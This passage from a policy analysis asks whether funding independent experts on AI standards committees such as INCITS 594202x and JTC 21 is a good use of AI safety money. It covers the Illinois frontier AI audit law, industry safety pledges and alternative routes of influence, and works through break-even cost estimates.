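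Consumer and environmental groups had warned about speed before the proposal came out. ECOS (2025) argued that entirely new standards are less suitable for fast-track procedures because they need more time for consensus. This applies to the AI standards, since JTC 21 had to write much of its text from scratch. ECOS also argued that a deadline should be shortened only once everyone involved has the resources to meet it. ANEC likewise wanted standards work to become faster without becoming less inclusive, according to CEN-CENELEC's *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*.

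ANEC's *The Revision of the Standardisation Regulation* also called for stable European funding for the Annex III organisations and for national governments to support participation. CEN-CENELEC's *ANEC joins CEN and CENELEC dialogue on standardization* describes an event where ANEC's representative proposed waived fees, free access to drafts and better training. Of these, free access to drafts would most help AI safety researchers outside the committees.

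The European Parliament and national governments can still add such measures, and SBS, ANEC and ECOS are well placed to argue for their own funding during that process. Academics and AI safety nonprofits have no Annex III organisation of their own. Unless one of the existing four takes up their case, they will have to ask for a permanent fund themselves.

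## Whether funding dedicated participants is a good use of safety money

A full-time seat on a committee costs about €330,000 over three years, counting salary, fees and an editor's travel. A funder could spend the same money on technical research or on advice to governments. To prefer the seat, a funder who wants to reduce harm from the most capable AI models has to accept five premises:

1. Standards will shape what the developers of those models do.
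2. People know enough about AI safety to write it down, and the text won't be obsolete when it comes out.
3. One more independent expert changes the text.
4. The change alters what developers do, and doesn't merely make a weak standard look respectable.
5. The money does more good here than elsewhere.

The argument needs all five, so it can't be more likely to succeed than its weakest premise.

### Whether standards will reach the most capable models

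JTC 21's standards will have the most legal weight, but they cover high-risk systems. An expert could therefore spend three years improving one of the standards without affecting how anyone tests whether a language model can help with a cyberattack.

A newer American project is much closer to what AI safety funders worry about. In June, ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited industry, government, academia and civil society to work on INCITS 594202x, a framework for managing the "unique risks" of frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose systems. These risks include new cybersecurity and biological threats. INCITS also runs the American mirror committee for SC 42, so the United States could later propose the text as an international standard.

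INCITS can't require anyone to follow the framework, but a new Illinois law gives developers a reason to pay attention to it. From January 2028, developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, they must describe how their frameworks incorporate national and international standards. They must also hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and a developer that skips the audit risks a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

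Two industry groups that opposed the law argued, in nearly identical words, that nobody has a credible system for such audits. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, said there were no widely recognised certification standards or licences for auditors. Fields (2026), writing for the trade association NetChoice, added that the bill contained no plan for developing them. These are quite good arguments for paying someone to write the missing standards, whether or not they are good arguments against the law.

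INCITS 594202x would fill only part of the gap. It would tell developers how to manage risk, but the two groups complained mainly about how to conduct an audit and who is qualified to do it. The auditor checks whether a developer has followed its own framework, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). If that framework left out the INCITS text, the auditor would probably have no reason to apply it. If the project takes the usual two to five years, it will finish between mid-2028 and mid-2031, after the audit requirement begins.

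Companies are moving faster than standards committees. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. They also promised to have minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. These pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. No committee could write a standard in the eight weeks between the announcement and the January deadline, so the companies will have to write their own. By the time a consensus standard appears, they may want the committee to approve what they already do.

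Governments may also rely on documents that no standards committee wrote. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but did not publish it. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote that month that the administration was regularly preventing the release of frontier models based on unspecified criteria. A voluntary standard matters less if a few officials decide which models are released.

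Six companies with six sets of minimum standards will probably want a common document eventually, and so will their auditors. State law also supports this expectation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the similar laws in California, New York and Illinois as a de facto national standard for compliance. Illinois would accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard instead, but only if that standard required audits at least as rigorous as its own. A 40 per cent chance that INCITS 594202x will shape what developers do seems reasonable, but the chance is much lower for JTC 21's current standards.

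### Whether safety knowledge is ready to write down

NIST's slide deck *The International AI Standards Landscape* sorts AI topics by how ready they are for standards. It lists terminology, testing methods, security and transparency between companies as urgent and ready. Datasets for testing and conformity assessment need more scientific work. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, needs significant foundational work.

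By this ranking, a researcher who designs tests can contribute a lot to a working group now, while one who studies the inner workings of models would do better to continue their research. The ranking also gives some support to the critics of the Illinois law, because audits are a form of conformity assessment.

Company safety frameworks contain some material a committee could use. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with international risk management standards. The frameworks had specific ideas that the standards lacked, such as capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer has to take extra precautions. But the companies often did not explain why they had chosen a threshold or how it related to the likelihood and severity of harm. The standards had a well-tested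 structure for such questions but were abstract, and the general ones did not explicitly cover the reporting of serious incidents.

A committee could fill many of these gaps by combining the two. Some contributors to the comparison, including James Gealy of SaferAI and Koen Holtman of the AI Standards Lab, work on standards, so they have an interest in finding useful work for a committee, but readers can check most of the gaps in the published documents. A committee could also draw on older industries. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) adapted risk management principles from fields such as aviation and nuclear power into 65 criteria, then used them to assess 12 companies' frameworks.

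The worry that the text will be out of date is harder to answer. Company frameworks only appeared in late 2023, according to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry-supported nonprofit, and they have to cover capabilities and risks that don't exist yet. ISO normally reviews its standards every five years. Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, points out that a committee can start a revision whenever it chooses, but the revision also takes time.

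How quickly a standard goes out of date depends on what it specifies. An auditor could easily check a clause that required extra safeguards for any model scoring above 60 per cent on a test of hacking skill, but within a year every new model might exceed that score, or developers might have trained their models on the questions. Another clause might require developers to set and justify their own thresholds before testing, and to decide in advance whether crossing one means adding safeguards, withholding the model or stopping development. Ziosi and colleagues recommend something similar. Such a clause could last for a decade, but it would let a developer choose a threshold so high that no model ever reached it. Critics of ISO/IEC 42001 made much the same complaint about companies setting their own targets.

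A committee could put the lasting requirements in the main standard and the tests in a separate document that it updates often. That would help, but members would still have to agree on how demanding the tests should be. Current knowledge therefore seems sufficient for clauses on responsibilities, incident reporting and outside testing, partly sufficient for test methods, and insufficient for most numerical limits.

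### Whether one more expert changes the text

Independent experts in JTC 21 did best when the law or the Commission supported them, so a funder can't easily tell how much difference the experts themselves made.

Suppose an expert's help would raise the chance that a clause on incident reporting is adopted from 90 to 95 per cent. The chance is already high because state laws require such reports. A clause on how much access outside testers should get has no legal support, and the expert's help would raise its chance from 10 to 30 per cent. The expert will usually succeed on incident reporting and usually fail on access for testers, but makes four times as much difference on access. A funder who counts successful proposals would encourage the expert to work on incident reporting, where the help makes less difference.

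Experts working on INCITS 594202x will have less legal support than those on JTC 21. No American body checks the finished text against a law and can refuse to cite it, as the Commission does. They will have to persuade companies, which are well organised. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, publicly backed the project when ANSI announced it. ANSI also chose him to moderate a session on the subject at its July 2026 summit, with experts from Microsoft, NIST and the University of California, Berkeley.

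The companies' support for the standard makes them more likely to use it, but also makes it harder to add a clause they dislike. A funder should therefore be wary of assuming both that the industry will adopt the standard and that an independent expert can easily change it.

Other people may already be doing the work a funded expert would do. Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity took part in the summit session, and NIST's staff contribute to the SC 42 series on testing AI, including two parts on red-teaming. Fort argues that AI safety institutes, the government bodies that evaluate advanced models, are particularly well placed to work on standards. They have technical staff, and unlike ISO they don't need income from selling standards. If governments pay these experts to attend, a private funder may not need to.

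However, Fort also found that the institutes had done fairly little standards work by 2024. Government experts may also have to follow national policy. NIST's slides list "solidifying American dominance in AI innovation" among its goals, which could conflict with a costly safety requirement that an independent expert is free to propose.

A small number of people write most of a standard's text, and many of the basic decisions in a project that began in 2026 are probably still to be made. A reasonable guess is that a full-time expert has a one in four chance, over three years, of securing an important change that would not have happened otherwise. The chance would be lower for the third or fourth safety researcher in the same group.

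### Whether a better text changes what developers do

A standard based on the leading companies' frameworks may require little immediate change from those companies, but it could have more effect on developers with weaker practices. It could also stop a leading company from quietly dropping a precaution when a competitor gets ahead, because abandoning a recognised standard would attract more attention than amending an internal policy.

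An independent expert could also do harm. A company that follows a weak standard can tell regulators that academics and safety researchers helped write it, which is more persuasive than saying its own staff did. This matters for the White House accord because the companies have promised minimum standards, but no outside body decides how strict those standards must be. Gold and Talcott (2026) reported in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* that the agreement raised questions about enforcement even before the government released it. A weak INCITS standard could make such self-policing look more rigorous than it is.

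If an expert stays away, the committee could still publish a weak standard, and people outside would know less about what was wrong with it. An expert on the committee can maintain an objection, and can criticise the draft publicly once it is open for comment. But an expert whose salary depends on the seat has a reason to describe a poor compromise as progress. The funder could reduce this pressure by promising to keep paying the salary for six months if the expert resigns over the standard's content.

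A funder can also judge a clause fairly simply, by asking whether an auditor could ever find that a company had broken it. If not, the expert has probably changed only the standard's wording. As the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights argues, auditors can't do much with vague commitments. Almost any company can claim to comply with a standard that tells developers to "consider" misuse. But if the standard requires someone outside the development team to test each model and report to the board before release, an auditor can ask for the report.

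Given an important change to a standard that developers pay attention to, an even chance that it alters what they do seems fair.

### Why nobody can measure the effect

These chances are guesses partly because nobody has a good way to measure what standards achieve. In *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, a report for NIST, Lane (2026) found no formal or shared method for measuring how standards development affects innovation and trust. Lane also found very little research, mostly descriptive, on whether standards achieve their goals, and even less for new technologies such as AI. One reason, according to Lane, is that people often treat publishing a standard as a goal in itself.

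Lane proposes that evaluators borrow methods from fields such as development economics. They would first write a *theory of change*, an account of how the money and work put into a standard should lead to the intended results. They would then estimate the *counterfactual*, what would have happened without the standard.

Suppose companies that adopt a standard have ten serious incidents in the year before and six in the year after, while similar companies that don't adopt it go from ten to eight. Two of the four fewer incidents among adopters would probably have disappeared anyway, so the standard prevented about two. Even this comparison can mislead, because companies that choose to adopt a standard may already be more careful than the others.

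This method would be difficult to use for frontier AI. Only six companies signed the White House accord, and if all of them adopted INCITS 594202x, no similar companies would be left to compare them with. Serious incidents are also hopefully rare, so a change from one to none would be very weak evidence.

Lane asks what happens with and without a standard, but a funder needs to know what difference one expert makes in the group that writes it. The funder can't observe what the same committee would have written without the expert. Besides comparing drafts, it could ask other members, in confidence, what the expert changed.

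Evaluation itself costs money. Lane mentions a proposed American programme of shared AI research resources that would have spent $5 million a year on evaluation, a little over 1 per cent of its $2.6 billion six-year budget. The same share of €330,000 would be about €3,800, enough for two weeks of an evaluator's time. Several funders would do better to pool their money and evaluate ten seats together.

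### A break-even example

A rough calculation can still show what a funder has to believe. The expected value of a seat is:

value of the seat = chance that the standard shapes developers × chance that the expert changes the text × chance that the change alters conduct × value of the change

Each chance assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. The calculation also assumes that the expert works only on topics that are ready for a standard. All of these inputs are assumptions, chosen for a full-time seat on INCITS 594202x:

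- chance that the standard shapes developers: 40 per cent
- chance that the expert changes the text: 25 per cent
- chance that the change alters conduct: 50 per cent
- cost of the seat: €330,000

Multiplying the three chances gives 5 per cent. The seat therefore breaks even when the change, once developers act on it, is worth €6.6 million (€330,000 ÷ 0.05).

Illinois counts an incident as catastrophic if it causes more than $1 billion in property damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. If we assume a €1 billion loss and leave out deaths and injuries, the change would have to reduce the chance of one such incident by 0.66 percentage points, say from 5 per cent to 4.34 per cent, over the years the standard is in use. That is a large effect for one clause, but not an absurd one if the clause makes several developers run a test they would otherwise have skipped.

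The table shows what happens to the break-even value when one of the chances changes and the others stay the same.

| Chance | Low guess | Break-even value | High guess | Break-even value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The standard shapes developers | 20% | €13.2 million | 60% | €4.4 million |
| The expert changes the text | 5% | €33 million | 40% | €4.1 million |
| The change alters conduct | 25% | €13.2 million | 75% | €4.4 million |

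Of the three, the chance of changing the text matters most because it is the most uncertain, but the value of the change matters far more than any of them. A funder who thinks the clause would lower the chance of a €1 billion incident by only 0.01 percentage points would value it at €100,000. The seat would then be worth €5,000, a tiny fraction of its cost. One who expects a reduction of 10 percentage points would value the clause at €100 million and the seat at €5 million, or 15 times its cost. Someone who expects a small reduction in the chance of a much larger disaster would also value the seat highly. People who disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is will therefore disagree about whether the seat is worth funding, even if they agree on everything about committees.

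The example leaves out the risk that the expert's presence makes a weak standard look respectable. Suppose there is a one in ten chance of this if the standard shapes developers, and that the harm is half as large as the benefit of a good change. This subtracts 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 2 per cent of the value of the change, leaving 3 per cent, and raises the break-even value from €6.6 million to €11 million.

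A part-time seat is better value on these figures. An active expert who works nine hours a week costs about €80,000 over three years. If that expert had a 15 per cent chance of changing the text, the change would need to be worth only about €2.7 million. Making the post full-time would raise that chance by ten percentage points for another €250,000, which would pay off only if the change were worth €12.5 million. The comparison is somewhat unfair to full-time experts, who can work on several standards at once or edit one, but it still suggests that a funder should have a specific reason to pay for more than a day or so a week.

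### Comparing a seat with other uses of the money

Whether a committee seat is worth its cost depends on how valuable the resulting change to the standard would be. A funder comparing two ways of getting the same clause into the same standard can ignore that value, because it is the same for both. The funder needs to know only how much each method costs and how likely it is to change the text.

Ten days of careful work on comments for a public enquiry would cost about €4,500 at the salary assumed for the seat. To match the full-time expert's chance per euro, the comments would need only a one in 300 chance of securing the change. Good comments probably have at least that chance, even though they arrive late. But 70 sets of comments on the same draft would not have 70 times the effect, and somebody in the group still has to defend them. A funder might therefore pay for comments first, and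 for a seat only if the comments need someone to argue for them.

Commenting on NIST's Zero Drafts costs about as little, and the timing is better because NIST takes comments on an outline before it writes the draft. A researcher can therefore object to the structure before a committee has spent years on it. Outside organisations can also hold listening sessions for NIST, so a nonprofit could collect the views of 30 safety researchers in an afternoon.

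The pilot is fairly small and slow. According to NIST's slides, it is producing documents on two of the four topics NIST first offered, including testing, the more useful subject for most safety researchers. Companies also use this route. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) drew on its member firms' expertise to comment on the testing outline in September 2025. When NIST presented the slides, its staff were still turning the outlines into text. A standards body must then take up the finished drafts, and its members can change them, so an expert who comments on a Zero Draft may still need an ally in the committee later.

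The EU's Code of Practice deals directly with general-purpose models, and work on it moved much faster than work in JTC 21. Independent experts led the drafting, more than 1,000 people and organisations contributed, and the Commission published the Code in July 2025, about ten months after the work began. Meta declined to sign it, but a researcher mainly worried about the most capable models would still have had more reason to spend those ten months on the Code than on a JTC 21 draft.

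It is too late to help write the first version of the EU's GPAI Code of Practice, but people can still influence how companies apply it. For example, one commitment in the Code requires providers to assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets these terms, compares them with practice in other safety-critical industries and gives providers a checklist. A lawyer who knows risk management could write something similar in a few months.

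Researchers can also write documents for companies to copy. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, shows what a developer's framework under the Code might look like. It is in the public domain, so companies can use its wording without permission. METR didn't need a committee's approval to publish it, but companies don't have to use it.

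Advice to legislators can have an effect much sooner. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) shows that the Illinois audit bill made no progress for more than a year after April 2025. Senators then filed four amendments between 11 and 21 May 2026, and the bill had passed both houses by 29 May, with a House vote of 110 to 0. An adviser with a good clause and the right contacts could have influenced a binding law in less than three weeks, although one hired a year earlier might have spent most of that time waiting.

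Legislators also hear from many other people. ARI reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published proposals for federal legislation. ARI wants the federal government to hold every large developer's safety framework to minimum standards. If Congress agreed, someone would still have to write those standards, so successful advice to legislators could make committee seats more valuable.

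Technical research is probably the strongest alternative use of the money. Once a researcher publishes a reliable test for dangerous capabilities, developers, governments and every standards committee can use it. Research is clearly the better choice for topics that aren't ready for standards, such as interpretability. But when a test already works, funding someone to write it into a standard and defend it in committee may achieve more than funding another paper.

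| Option | Rough cost | Time before it can have an effect | Who can take part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full-time seat | €330,000 for three years | Two to five years | Committee members |
| Comments at public enquiry | €4,500 for ten days | Months to a year or more | Anyone |
| NIST's Zero Drafts | €4,500 for ten days | Probably several years | Anyone |
| Guidance on the Code of Practice | €50,000 for six months | Months | Anyone can publish guidance; the Commission oversees the Code |
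| Advice to legislators | €100,000 a year per adviser | Weeks to years | Anyone, but contacts help |
| Technical research | €100,000 a year per researcher, plus computing | Often more than a year | Anyone with the skills; results usually public |

The cost estimates are based on the same salary for everyone, which probably understates the cost of research. On these comparisons, funding a committee seat is not generally the best use of safety money. It can still be the best use for particular seats, where the text matters, the relevant knowledge exists, and nobody else in the group is likely to argue for it.

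### Which seats to fund

INCITS 594202x is the best current candidate for a funder concerned about the most capable models, because it covers the right subject and started recently. SC 42's document on testing large language models is also relevant, but SaferAI's standards lead already edits it, so a second safety expert would probably add less.

For funders focused on frontier safety, the case is weakest for JTC 21's present drafts. A funder concerned with discrimination in hiring or unsafe medical devices could reasonably reach the opposite conclusion, because those drafts should gain legal force. JTC 21 would become the most attractive committee for frontier safety if the Commission requested harmonised standards for general-purpose models. Funders could prepare for that by helping one or two experts join a national mirror committee now, which costs little in countries that don't charge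 fees.

Academics with permanent posts are good candidates because they can publish less with little risk to their careers and are likely to stay for the whole project. Engineers who have worked on safety in aviation or medical devices may be even better, since many of the clauses that are ready to write resemble ones they already know. The case for funding postdocs who will soon need another job is weak, unless they want a career in standards. These postdocs could instead comment on a Zero Draft or publish a test method, and still get credit for their work.

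A three-year grant for one or two days a week seems the best starting point. After the first year, the funder could check that the expert has access to the drafts and is working on clauses that an auditor could use. If other members then choose the expert as an editor, the funder has good reason to make the post full-time and extend the grant to five years. A one-year grant makes sense only for someone who already has a seat, or to help an established member through a busy comment period.
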